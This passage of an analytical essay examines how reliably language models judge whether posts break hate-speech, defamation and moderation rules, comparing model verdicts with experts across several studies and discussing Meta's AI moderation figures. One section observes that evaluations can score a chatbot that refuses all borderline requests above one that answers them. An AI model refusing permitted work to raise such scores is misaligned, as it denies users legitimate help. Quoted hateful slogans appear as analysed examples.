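The comparison with judges is also uneven. The choice-of-law study compared repeated answers from one model with single answers from many judges, so it measured one model's stability against agreement among judges. A fairer comparison would use many different models, and these can disagree sharply even when each is steady. In Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, researchers asked five leading models whether someone should break a contract when a better opportunity came along and the other side could be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended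 a breach 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. The models were giving advice, not deciding whether a definition applied, but their answers show that one model's steadiness is a poor guide to another's verdicts.

Models can also agree with one another where experts do not. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from a Thai bar exam. Examiners and models agreed well where the grading regulation prescribed how to score an answer. On some points the regulation did not cover, two examiners read it one way and the third another, and both readings were coherent. On those points, 22 of the 26 models gave scores in or near the majority's range. An exam board that chose its model by agreement with the three examiners would probably adopt the majority's reading without having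 decided that it was correct.

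## Telling model error from legal indeterminacy

When a model and a lawyer disagree about a post, the model may have made a mistake, or the law may leave the case open. A verdict is a model error if the rule and the known facts exclude it, or if it changes for a reason irrelevant to both. Hart and Dworkin disagreed about whether the law leaves hard cases open, but researchers can sort many cases without settling that dispute. They can check whether experts agree, and whether the model gives the same verdict when someone repeats or rewords the prompt.

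The table combines these two checks. The experts' views in it are real, but the model's answers are hypothetical.

| | The model's verdict is stable | The model's verdict changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts agree** | The model always flags the bare slogan "Foreigners out!", which German experts consider lawful. This is probably a model error. | The model flags "Still too few synagogues on fire", which German experts consider punishable, but clears it when the prompt puts the exceptions first. This is a model error. |
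| **Experts split** | The model always answers that trading a gun for cocaine is "using" the gun, a question that split the US Supreme Court. The verdict is defensible, but its stability does not make it right. | The model flags "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall", which split three annotators, on some runs and not on others. Either verdict may be defensible, but changing it is an error. |

The model makes the same mistake about "Foreigners out!" every time, so running the prompt again would never expose it, and only a comparison with lawyers does. The model's verdict on the synagogue post changes, which is enough to show that something is wrong, and the experts' agreement shows which verdict is the mistake.

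The gun case is *Smith v. United States* (1993), one of several that Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani put to law students in *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (2011). A federal statute lengthens the sentence of anyone who "uses" a firearm in relation to a drug trafficking offence. The defendant had offered to trade his gun to an undercover officer for cocaine. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that this was a use of the gun. Lower courts then had to follow the majority, so the question moved from the bottom row of the table to the top.

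The tweet about deportation shows why an unstable model is a problem even when the legal question is open. A platform using that model would remove one person's tweet and leave up another's identical one, with no legal reason for treating them differently.

Small samples can put a case in the wrong part of the table. If 80% of competent lawyers would call a post unlawful, three lawyers picked at random would still be unanimous 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³), making the case look settled. Similarly, a model that departs from its usual verdict on one run in ten will give the same verdict in all three runs 73% of the time.

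A split can also mislead, because one side may be wrong. The American legal lexicographer Bryan Garner accepts that disagreement alone does not establish ambiguity, since lawyers and judges make mistakes. But he regards persistent disagreement among careful readers as evidence that a text supports more than one serious reading. It seems right to treat the bottom row of the table the same way, as evidence of indeterminacy that further tests could strengthen or overturn.

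### Models falter on many of the texts that divide people

If models mostly disagreed with people about cases that also divide people, a disagreement would be weaker evidence of model error. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested for this pattern with yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 published political science studies. One task was to decide whether a speech treats climate change as a security issue. For each study, 13 language models and the three authors, who are doctoral students, classified the same 100 texts under the same written instructions. The authors did not discuss the texts with one another.

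Agreement among the three people (α) ranged from 0.87 on negative campaigning to −0.02 on emotive rhetoric. The table separates the seven studies with higher agreement from the seven with lower agreement. The last row is a rough calculation from the published averages.

| | Higher human agreement | Lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Average α among the people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Average α between a model and a person (all models but the oldest) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
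| Chance that two randomly drawn models disagree when the people are unanimous | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| The same when the people split | 25% | 24% |
| How often a model matches the majority when the people split | 66% | 65% |
| How often a model matches the people when they are unanimous | about 93% | about 90% |

The models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. On texts that divided the people, the models disagreed among themselves about three times as often as on other texts, and they sided with the majority about two-thirds of the time, compared with half by chance.

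Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a disagreement with a human label should not automatically count as a model error. This follows from their results, but many of the disagreements could still be model errors. The people were unanimous on many more texts than they split on, and by the same rough calculation, the unanimous texts account for more than a third of the cases in which a model departed from the majority. Those cases are the most likely to be model errors, though a fourth person would sometimes have disagreed with the other three too, and the average includes some old, weak models.

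Experts also disagreed about the texts that divided the models most. Five political scientists who specialize in the subjects of two of the studies classified 20 texts each. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on the texts that divided the models least and 60% of the time on those that divided them most, not much more than the 50% expected from coin tosses.

Disagreement between models was a better guide to difficult texts than changes in a single model's answers. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven open models ten times on each text with the randomness turned up. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B changed its verdict at least once on 41% of the texts that divided people, compared with 11% of the others. Google's Gemma 3 27B did so on only 2% of the texts that divided people and 1% of the others, so someone who only reruns the prompt could mistake a contested case for a clear one. Gemma's answers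 varied more when the researchers added or removed parts of the prompt, such as the classification rules, and they varied most on texts that divided people.

These were political science categories, not legal definitions. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to law. It covers the Court's opinion and the dissent from each of 110 US Supreme Court cases. Three annotators with legal training answered 14 questions about the reasoning in each opinion, such as whether it relied mainly on a law's text or on its purpose. They could also answer "Unknown/Hard to Say". Pairs of annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time (κ = 0.47).

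Ten models then answered the same questions. All ten chose "Hard to Say" more often when the annotators had split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three had given different answers. The models also tended to agree with people more often on questions where people agreed more with one another. On the five questions with the highest human agreement (76% to 81%), models and people agreed 75% to 79% of the time. On whether an opinion favoured formal or substantive equality, both rates of agreement were close to 50%.

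Part of this pattern comes from the design. With three possible answers, three annotators can all differ only if one of them chooses "Hard to Say". Many opinions also contain nothing relevant to a given question, and the models may have been responding to that lack of evidence rather than recognizing that the evidence supported two readings. The questions are also about how judges reason, not whether conduct meets a legal definition. Most models disagreed with an annotator most often by answering "Hard to Say" when the annotator took a side. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 most often disagreed by choosing the opposite side, so the strongest models were not the most cautious.

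### Other reasons for shared difficulty

People and models can struggle with the same case even when the law settles it. The post may lack context, the written instructions may be poor, or the models may have learned the same confusions from human writing. Each explanation predicts a different result when a researcher changes one of these factors.

If context is missing, supplying it should help. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested this on 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which crowd workers rated for toxicity. Each worker marked a range of acceptable scores instead of a single score. A wide range meant the worker was unsure, while ranges at different points on the scale meant the workers disagreed, even if each was confident.

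One group of workers saw only the comment, and another also saw the comment it was replying to. A third group saw only the comment but had extra guidelines, which other workers had written after discussing their disagreements. One guideline was that statements about policies rather than people are not toxic. Seeing the earlier comment narrowed the ranges by 25.7% for the tenth of comments that had caused the most doubt. The guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% for the tenth that had caused the most disagreement. In a parallel test on the similarity of word pairs, the reductions were 21.4% and 22.2% respectively.

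A tenth of 50 comments is only five. Comments picked for extreme scores would also tend to score lower with new raters even if nothing else changed. This tendency cannot explain the whole result, because neither remedy significantly reduced the problem that the other was meant to solve. Context may even have slightly increased disagreement across all the comments, though the increase was too small to be sure of. Two lawyers who learn exactly what a speaker was referring to may likewise find that they disagree about whether the law forbids it.

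Chen and Zhang did not test whether the people who discussed a comment came to agree about it, since different people applied the guidelines. An experiment that did so would be more informative about legal indeterminacy. Lawyers could judge a post separately, exchange reasons, and judge it again. A disagreement should disappear if one lawyer had merely overlooked a precedent, but legal indeterminacy becomes the better explanation if the disagreement persists among lawyers who know the same facts and authorities. Agreement after discussion is harder to interpret, because a junior lawyer may give in to a senior one. The second verdict should therefore be private, and lawyers who change their minds should state which argument persuaded them.

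Better instructions can also reduce disagreement. For the task of separating political from military content in records of foreign policy discussions, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people doing the task rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several of the newer models reached similar agreement with them, while two small models got worse. The three people were partly following rules they had written themselves, but crowd workers also disagreed less with the new instructions.

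But poor instructions do not explain everything. In two further studies, Nakamura and colleagues used the original researchers' own instructions and coders. In one, on nostalgia in political language, the chance that two models disagreed was 16% when the original coders agreed and 30% when the coders disagreed. In the other, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Researchers labelling posts cannot redefine "incitement" to suit their study, as a political scientist can with "political content". If a guideline states what courts have already decided, for example that "sections of the population" includes refugees, agreement under it suggests that the earlier disagreement came from ignorance of the law. If the researcher invents an answer to an open legal question, agreement shows only that people can follow the researcher's rule. The law remains unsettled, so a model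 that departs from the invented answer has not misapplied the statute.

Training on human writing is the hardest explanation to rule out. In Nakamura's study, crowd workers also disagreed more on the texts on which the models disagreed. This could happen because the texts were ambiguous, or because the models had learned laypeople's misunderstandings. Posts that confuse laypeople but not lawyers could separate the two explanations. For example, "I am not sure whether John knows what he's doing" counts as disparaging in German law, though many laypeople would not think so. If models classify such posts inconsistently, the cause is a common misunderstanding rather than unclear law.

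Training can also make a model look stable on questions that divided experts. Zheng and colleagues gave the ten models only the facts and the main legal question from each of their 110 cases. Every case had a dissent, but the models gave the Court's answer 91% of the time, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to recall of the actual rulings. A model's confident answer about trading a gun for cocaine may also come from recall, so a test of legal judgment should use new or invented cases.

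### When experts agree on a mistake

Experts can also agree and be wrong, particularly when they have the same training, work in the same office or read the leading cases the same way. A model that classified the NPD's slogan as lawful in 2021 would have contradicted the courts in Düsseldorf and Münster, but Germany's highest administrative court reached the same conclusion as the model two years later.

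Asking for a reason on each element of the definition could have revealed the problem earlier. The Münster judges had skipped a step required by their own statement of the law, and a reviewer with a list of the steps could have noticed the omission without knowing how the appeal would end. The same check works on a model. If it clears a post on the ground that refugees are not a protected group, it has misstated German law, whatever the right verdict is.

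The reasons people give for their answers can also be evidence of legal indeterminacy. Suppose two lawyers agree about whom a post targets and what it demands, but one thinks it incites hatred and the other thinks it only expresses contempt. They disagree only about an element of the definition that has no sharp boundary, and each can see why the other's view is reasonable.

A model's written reasons need more caution, because a model can write a plausible justification for a verdict it reached another way. The legal expert who read the contradictory answers in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study found none of them unsound, so reading a single answer would not have revealed a model's instability.

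### Measuring doubt and disagreement separately

A researcher with verdicts from several experts may want a single number for how open a case is. Dong and colleagues propose a measure called DELTA. It gives each rater a written policy and a concrete case and asks two questions: does the policy permit this, and does the policy prohibit it? A rater who answers "yes" and then "no" gets a score of 1, and one who answers "no" and then "yes" gets 0. A rater who gives the same answer to both gets 0.5. If x̄ is the average score, the disagreement on that case is:

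d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

This is twice the chance that two randomly drawn verdicts conflict, so its maximum is 1 instead of one half. A policy's DELTA score is the average of d over all cases.

One policy that Dong and colleagues tested prohibits expression that a reasonable person would interpret as encouraging violence. In one of their cases, based on a real controversy, an English instructor shared an article about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump with the comment "If you're gonna shoot, man, don't miss." Suppose three of five raters think the policy permits the post, one thinks it prohibits the post, and one cannot say. Their scores are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0.5, so x̄ is 0.7 and d is 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.84.

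The score divides exactly into doubt within raters and disagreement between them. The first part is four times the average of x(1 − x), where x is a rater's score. Only the undecided rater contributes, so it is 4 × 0.25 / 5 = 0.20. The second part is four times the variance of the scores. The average of the squared scores is 3.25 / 5 = 0.65, the variance is 0.65 − 0.7² = 0.16, and the second part is 0.64. Other sets of ratings divide differently:

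| Ratings | d | Doubt within raters | Disagreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The last two rows have similar totals but call for different remedies. More context may help five undecided raters, but five confident raters who disagree with each other may need to discuss the rule.

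A score of 0.5 can also mean that a rule doesn't address the case, rather than that the rater is in doubt. Dong and colleagues give the example of a student who uses AI to quiz herself when a policy bans AI for homework. A rater may give this 0.5 because the policy neither permits nor prohibits it. But criminal law allows whatever it does not forbid, so a lawyer applying a criminal statute would normally treat silence as permission and give a score of 1. Researchers using DELTA for criminal offences would need to tell raters about this default, or gaps in a statute's coverage would count as ambiguity.

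Dong and colleagues also built a cheaper version in which a language model replaces the human raters. They compared it with human answers on 20 campus speech policies and 20 cases, with 30 people rating each policy. The two sets of scores ranked the policies only somewhat similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.48 (1 would be a perfect match). With only 20 policies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from just above 0 to about 0.75. Directly asking a model to rate each policy's ambiguity worked much less well.

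The simulated version cannot yet replace a panel of lawyers, because Dong and colleagues compared it only with members of the public, and in only one subject area. DELTA scores also depend on the chosen cases and raters. A statute will look clear if every test case is easy, and scores from studies that use different cases are not comparable.

### When preferences look like ambiguity

Raters may also disagree because they want different outcomes. Dong and colleagues recruited equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents, and many of the cases concerned American political disputes. If Democrats and Republicans judged the instructor's post differently because of their opinions of Trump, DELTA would record that as ambiguity in the policy.

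There is good evidence that preferences affect how people with some legal training read statutes. In *Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010), Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani surveyed nearly 1,000 law students. According to the abstract, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cool Forthcoming Article*, the students' policy preferences biased their judgments about whether they themselves found a statute ambiguous, but not their judgments about whether ordinary readers would disagree about its meaning.

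The same researchers then asked over 1,500 law students, most of them in their first semester, how they would interpret statutes such as the one in the gun case. The students first stated which outcome they preferred as a matter of policy, then had to put that preference aside and choose a reading. Their readings still tended to match their preferences when they judged the text's ordinary meaning or its drafters' intent, but less so when they judged how ordinary readers would understand it. The journal version of the paper, *Policy Preferences and Legal Interpretation* (2013), draws the same conclusion.

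The correlation does not show whether the preference or the reading came first, since students who find a reading natural may come to like its result. First-year students may also be worse than judges at setting their preferences aside. But the finding is a reason not to rely on experts' reports of whether a case is hard. Lawyers may sincerely find a plain statute unclear because they dislike what it requires, or overlook a real ambiguity because they like the result.

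Researchers can test whether politics affects lawyers' verdicts by giving them two versions of a post, one attacking a left-wing politician and the other attacking a right-wing politician in the same words and circumstances. If a lawyer's verdict changes, the statute's wording cannot be the reason. The test only works when the law protects both targets equally, which may not be true in Germany if one post is about a minority and the other is about the majority.

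Asking experts to predict what a court would decide does not seem to solve the problem. Farnsworth and colleagues found that students tended to predict the rulings they preferred. Asking how ordinary readers would understand a text works better, and it suits defamation because English courts already ask this about posts. It suits technical terms less well, because most ordinary readers do not know which groups German courts count as "sections of the population". For such terms, researchers would have to ask lawyers how other lawyers would read them. Nobody appears to have tested whether that question also reduces the bias.

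## What this means for evaluations that test policy-following

A policy-following evaluation scores a chatbot by the share of its answers that a judge finds compliant with a policy. Suppose a company forbids its chatbot to write anything that incites hatred against immigrants. A tester asks for a slogan against immigration, and the chatbot writes "Deport them all!" An LLM judge then reads the policy and the slogan and returns "violation" or "compliant".

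In these evaluations, the contested label is the judge's verdict. If the judge counts borderline slogans about immigration as violations, a chatbot that refuses to write any slogan on the subject will outscore one that writes them. If 20 of 100 test requests lead to borderline slogans, the gap would be 20 points, although neither chatbot has clearly broken the rule.

When testers evaluate a model as a judge, they compare its verdict on a post with a human reference label, which may be contested. The same problem affects chatbot tests indirectly, because testers often check an LLM judge against human labels before using it to score other models.

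### How high a score can go

Suppose three experts label 300 posts. They agree on 200 and split two to one on the other 100, and the majority verdict becomes the reference label. All three experts match the label on the 200 posts they agree on, and two of the three match it on each of the other 100. The average expert therefore matches 200 + 100 × 2/3, or about 267 posts (89%).

Even this score is inflated, because each expert's own vote helped decide the label. An equally competent fourth expert would score lower, by an amount that depends on how lawyers in general divide over the contested posts. If they divide evenly, three experts will agree by chance on a quarter of these posts, so 100 splits would come from about 133 contested posts. The fourth expert would match the label on the 167 clear posts and half of the 133, and score 78%. If lawyers divide 80 to 20 on each contested post, 100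 splits would come from about 208 contested posts, and the fourth expert would score 82%.

| | Lawyers divide 50–50 | Lawyers divide 80–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average member of the panel | 89% | 89% |
| A fourth, equally competent expert | 78% | 82% |
| A model that always gives the more common view | 78% (neither view is more common) | 93% |

A model can thus beat the average panel member by predicting what most lawyers would say, without understanding the law any better. Small differences in score can also be due to chance. On 300 posts, a score of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 93%, so a rise from 89% to 92% is weak evidence of greater skill.

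### Rewriting the policy

Testers can try to remove contested labels by making the policy clearer. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach on 56 rules adapted from a "constitution" Anthropic published for its Claude models. Five open models judged whether chatbot answers complied with each rule. On 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations.

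Adapting the rules probably caused some of this disagreement. Anthropic's original rules asked a model to choose the better of two answers, for example the one that most supported freedom and equality. He and colleagues rewrote these comparisons as requirements, so that every answer "must support and encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Judges may reasonably disagree about whether a soup recipe, which doesn't encourage brotherhood, breaks that rule.

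To measure disagreement, He and colleagues use entropy. If a share p of the interpreters find that an answer complies, the entropy is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It is 0 when they all agree and 1 when they split evenly. A four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

He and colleagues tried two ways of lowering entropy. One was to add instructions modelled on the canons of construction, the rules of thumb that courts use to read statutes. They wrote 12 such prompts, including one that told the model to read a rule narrowly, by its text, and another to read it broadly, by its purpose. On the five rules with the most disagreement, entropy was highest or nearly highest without any such instruction. Many of the prompts lowered entropy for a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for a rule that answers must show a desire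 solely for humanity's benefit.

Someone still has to choose the canon, and that choice matters because the narrow and broad prompts often led to opposite verdicts. Hart and Fuller disagreed in much the same way about the truck in the park. If a tester tells every judge to read narrowly, the judges agree more because the tester has already chosen one side of the dispute.

In the other method, a program repeatedly rewrote a rule and kept the version that produced the least disagreement. The 12 interpreters in this experiment were a single model, Qwen2.5, given each of the 12 prompts in turn. For the rule "minimize overall threats to humanity", average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033. This is roughly the drop you would see if one interpreter went from dissenting in every conversation to dissenting in one of every 12.

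Rewriting a rule about torture and slavery reduced its entropy from 0.265 to 0.027. The original required answers to "discourage and oppose" these practices, while the new version only forbids promoting or condoning them. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning. A lawyer probably would, because a soup recipe clearly complies with the new rule but arguably breaks the old one. He et al. acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended. For example, a rule that every answer satisfies would have an entropy of zero.

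Clear principles can still produce different verdicts if nobody specifies how to combine them. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) studied lists of principles that a model had inferred from people's choices between two chatbot answers. They applied each list in two ways. In one, an LLM judge read the whole list and picked the better answer. In the other, a model cast a separate vote for each principle and a program counted the votes.

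The two methods picked the same answer 73.4% of the time. Random picks would agree about 50% of the time, so κ is about 0.47. Agreement rose to 78.4% after Clifford and colleagues filtered out weak principles and reworded unclear ones. When two models both classified a principle as applicable, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73.0% of the time, compared with 80.5% within a single model.

Clifford and colleagues conclude that a test always measures a list of principles together with the method of applying it. Statutes often specify more of that method. Section 130 states which elements must all be present and which are alternatives, so a program can apply its logic. The German law of insult is more like Clifford's lists, because a judge has to decide in each case how much weight to give honour and free expression.

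### When models agree more than people

A longer policy can state how its conditions combine and decide many borderline cases in advance. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes such policies, which Berlin and Swanda developed at Cisco with the help of AI. The one on harassment has over 300 lines of required elements, exceptions and worked examples. Three human annotators and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) used the same policies to judge whether each of 392 conversations from a safety benchmark showed an attempt to cause or obtain the harm in question.

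The table shows how often each group of three failed to agree. The last two columns give the published rates as approximate numbers of conversations.

| Category | People, per 1,000 | Models, per 1,000 | People, conversations | Models, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 | 9 | 5 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 | 17 | 15 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 | 118 | 33 |

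The models were clearly more consistent on non-violent crime, a broad category that ranges from copyright infringement to making drugs. The difference on hate speech was about four conversations, which could be chance. The benchmark has no hate speech category, so most of the agreement on hate speech was probably about conversations that plainly contained none.

Labels aren't necessarily more correct when models disagree less often, since the models may share a misreading. These documents may also suit models better than people, because Berlin and Swanda refined them by finding conversations on which models disagreed and adding a ruling for each gap. They used other data for this, but the wording was still adapted to models.

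Finding out who was right requires examining the cases, as Berlin and Swanda did for the 91 verdicts on which most of the people disagreed with most of the models. They found that annotators often filed a conversation under one category when several applied, or reacted to a death threat that had no identifiable target. These look like human errors under Cisco's policy documents, but following a company's own policy closely is no evidence that a label matches the law.

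On ordinary ChatGPT conversations, replacing a one-paragraph definition of harassment with the full document cut disagreements between GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000. Part of this drop is probably because the full document defines harassment more narrowly. It excludes fiction without a real target and hostility toward an AI, which leaves fewer positive cases to disagree about. Correcting for chance agreement would show how much of the improvement remains.

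Even with the detailed documents, the three strongest models still disagreed 191 times across the three categories. Berlin and Swanda examined a sample of these disagreements and judged most of the cases truly ambiguous. Each model had cited a different provision of the same document, for instance a rule on slurs and an exception for education.

### Checking the judge on hard cases

Testers should compare an LLM judge with experts before trusting it, and the result depends heavily on which items they use. *LEGALSCOPE* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models and model settings on answering law exam questions and arguing legal issues taken from real Chinese judgments. GPT-5.5 scored all the answers, and people scored a sample.

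The automatic scores had a correlation of 0.91 with human scores on the exam answers, but only 0.31 with the average of two practising lawyers' scores on the real cases. The scorer could compare each exam response with a reference answer. For the cases, it had to judge whether the cited law was relevant, whether the argument kept to the given facts, and whether the conclusion followed.

Disagreement between the two lawyers explains little of the drop. Their κ, weighted by the size of each disagreement, was between 0.56 and 0.68. If their scores were that reliable, a perfect scorer's results should still correlate with their average at roughly 0.85 to 0.9. The 0.31 figure is rough, though, because the lawyers scored answers to only ten prompts.

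Han and colleagues tried three versions of the scoring instructions on the same 200 answers. The automatic averages were 76.8, 56.3 and 71.3, while one lawyer's average was 75.5. The first version came closest to the lawyer's average, but they rejected it because it gave high marks too freely, a problem that comparing averages would not have exposed. With the final version, GPT-5.5 on its high setting ranked first on the real cases by automatic score and ninth by the lawyers' scores. GPT-5.5 may have favoured its own style, though the lawyers' ranking is based on far fewer prompts.

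These scores measure argument quality, but yes-or-no verdicts can mislead in the same way. Suppose a judge agrees with lawyers on 98% of clear posts and 60% of contested ones. In a check where 90% of the posts are clear, it will agree with the lawyers 94% of the time. If the tester then uses it on disputes, half of which involve contested posts, agreement will fall to 79%.

### Remedies and their costs

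Testers can report separate scores for disputed and undisputed items. For example, on the 300 posts described earlier, Model A might match the reference label on all 200 undisputed posts and 67 of the 100 disputed ones, while Model B matches it on all 100 disputed posts but only 167 of the undisputed ones. Both would score 89%, but Model B would contradict the experts on one in six of the posts on which they all agree. On the disputed posts, testers can check whether each model keeps its verdict when the policy is reworded.

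This requires several expert labels for every post, which is expensive when the experts are lawyers. A small panel will still miss some contested posts.

Another option is to keep the full distribution of labels. If two of three experts consider a post unlawful, the tester records 67% and compares this with the probability that the model gives. Berlin and Swanda cite researchers who favour preserving disagreement, but prefer to write a rule that removes it. Distributions need large panels, because even if seven of ten experts call a post unlawful, the true share among all such experts could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Another limitation is that a distribution describes what lawyers think, and most of them may be wrong.

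Allowing the verdict "undecided" would let a model report that the rule or the known facts do not settle a case. In the German defamation competition, one team had to treat unsettled posts as "not punishable". But a model that always answered "undecided" would never make an error, so that answer needs a penalty too. If an error loses one point and "undecided" loses 0.2, a model does best to give a verdict only when it is at least 80% sure. The tester has to choose the penalty for "undecided", and a larger one will favour models that guess.

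A platform can send undecided cases to a person. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes a workflow in which models decide easy cases quickly and give human experts reasons on the hard ones. A model can also point out the relevant clauses of the policy. The main cost is staff. If a platform received a million reports a day and sent 2% of them to experts who spent five minutes on each, it would need more than 200 experts working eight-hour days.

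Escalation also depends on the model identifying hard cases. Gemma 3 almost never changed its verdict on texts that divided people, so a system that escalated only unstable verdicts would miss most of those texts. The experts may also disagree, in which case escalation gives the user a decision from an accountable person but does not give the tester a more reliable reference label.

### Judging hard decisions by reasons and procedure

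Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that accuracy is the wrong measure for hard cases. The US Supreme Court decided 43 free speech cases in the 20 years to June 2024, and 26 of them had dissents. Huang asks whose decision should count as the truth when scoring a model if the justices cannot agree. Supreme Court cases are unusually difficult, but Huang's argument does not depend on hard cases being common. Huang accepts that most moderation decisions are easy and that platforms should make those accurately, quickly and transparently.

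Hard cases differ in what would help resolve them. One of Huang's examples is the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead". An American may read this as a friendly name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, and a Dutch reader may read it as a slur from the Second World War. Knowing who wrote it, and for whom, could settle which meaning was intended. More facts would not have settled the dispute over the "Napalm Girl" photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack in Vietnam, because Facebook had to choose between protecting children and allowing people to document a war. It removed the photograph under its rule against child nudity, then restored it because of its historical importance.

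For such decisions, Huang proposes judging whether the explanation addresses the facts, the rules and the user's concerns, and whether the procedure tells users about the decision and lets them comment and appeal. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to give reasons and handle complaints. A test based on this proposal could check whether a model identified the conflict between two rules, answered the best argument for the other side and noticed which facts were missing.

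The obvious objection is that users need one answer, because a post is either online or removed, and people want to know which before they publish. Good reasons do not make up for treating identical posts differently. A model can also give sound reasons for opposite conclusions, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme showed, so it could do well on reasons while deciding almost at random.

Huang counts consistency and predictability among the qualities of a good moderation system, and does not propose withholding a verdict. The proposal is convincing as long as a test of hard cases measures whether verdicts are stable as well as the reasons given for them. A platform may choose either of two defensible verdicts, but should then apply it to everybody. Scoring the reasons will still be expensive, because *LEGALSCOPE*'s results suggest that a model cannot yet replace lawyers for this task.

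### What counted as a mistake at Meta

Meta is handing much of its moderation to language models. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, models took over about half of the requests that people used to handle in 2025. Meta plans to raise this share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. It defends the change by claiming that the models make 13% fewer mistakes than people, but the statement that Harrison Dupré quotes does not define a mistake.

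Meta's published methods suggest that a removal probably counts as correct when human reviewers judge that the post broke the company's rules. Meta's *False Positive Volume* describes an enforcement mistake as removing content that complied with those rules. To estimate how many removals were correct, people label a sample of posts. Meta says two people may review the same sample and a third breaks any tie, so a two-to-one majority can become the reference label. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) adds that Meta compares new AI systems with its "most experienced reviewers" before using them.

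If the 13% figure comes from similar methods, a "mistake" is a decision that differs from that of other Meta reviewers. According to The Decoder, the models were also trained on human reviewers' past decisions, which may make them good at predicting what most reviewers would say. In the 80–20 example above, the fourth expert disagrees with the reference label on 18% of posts, and a model that always gives the more common view disagrees on 7%. That model would make 60% fewer "mistakes" than the expert without being any better at interpreting the rules.

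The improvement is also small in absolute terms. Social Media Today quotes Meta's estimate that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook were correct in the third quarter of 2025. If 10 of every 100 removals by people were wrong, 13% fewer mistakes would reduce that to 8.7. Differences in how reviewers label borderline posts could easily account for a gap of about one post in a hundred.

Changes in labelling have had larger effects on Meta's figures. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes this to better training and new procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. The rules also change, and the digital rights group SMEX objects that Meta now measures violations under the looser standards it adopted in January 2025. The comparison between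 AI and people is fair only if both judged the same posts under the same version of the rules.

An average can also hide where mistakes occur. In Meta's early tests on adult sexual solicitation, AI reduced mistakes by more than 60%. If the 13% average includes that area, the models must have reduced mistakes much less elsewhere, or made more mistakes than people. Employees complain particularly about lost nuance in languages other than English. Huang argues more generally that even 99.99% accuracy would be worrying if most of the remaining errors affected minorities.

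Meta could make its claim much easier to assess by publishing how often its experienced reviewers agree with one another in each language and policy area. It could then report the mistake rates of people and AI separately for the posts where those reviewers agree.
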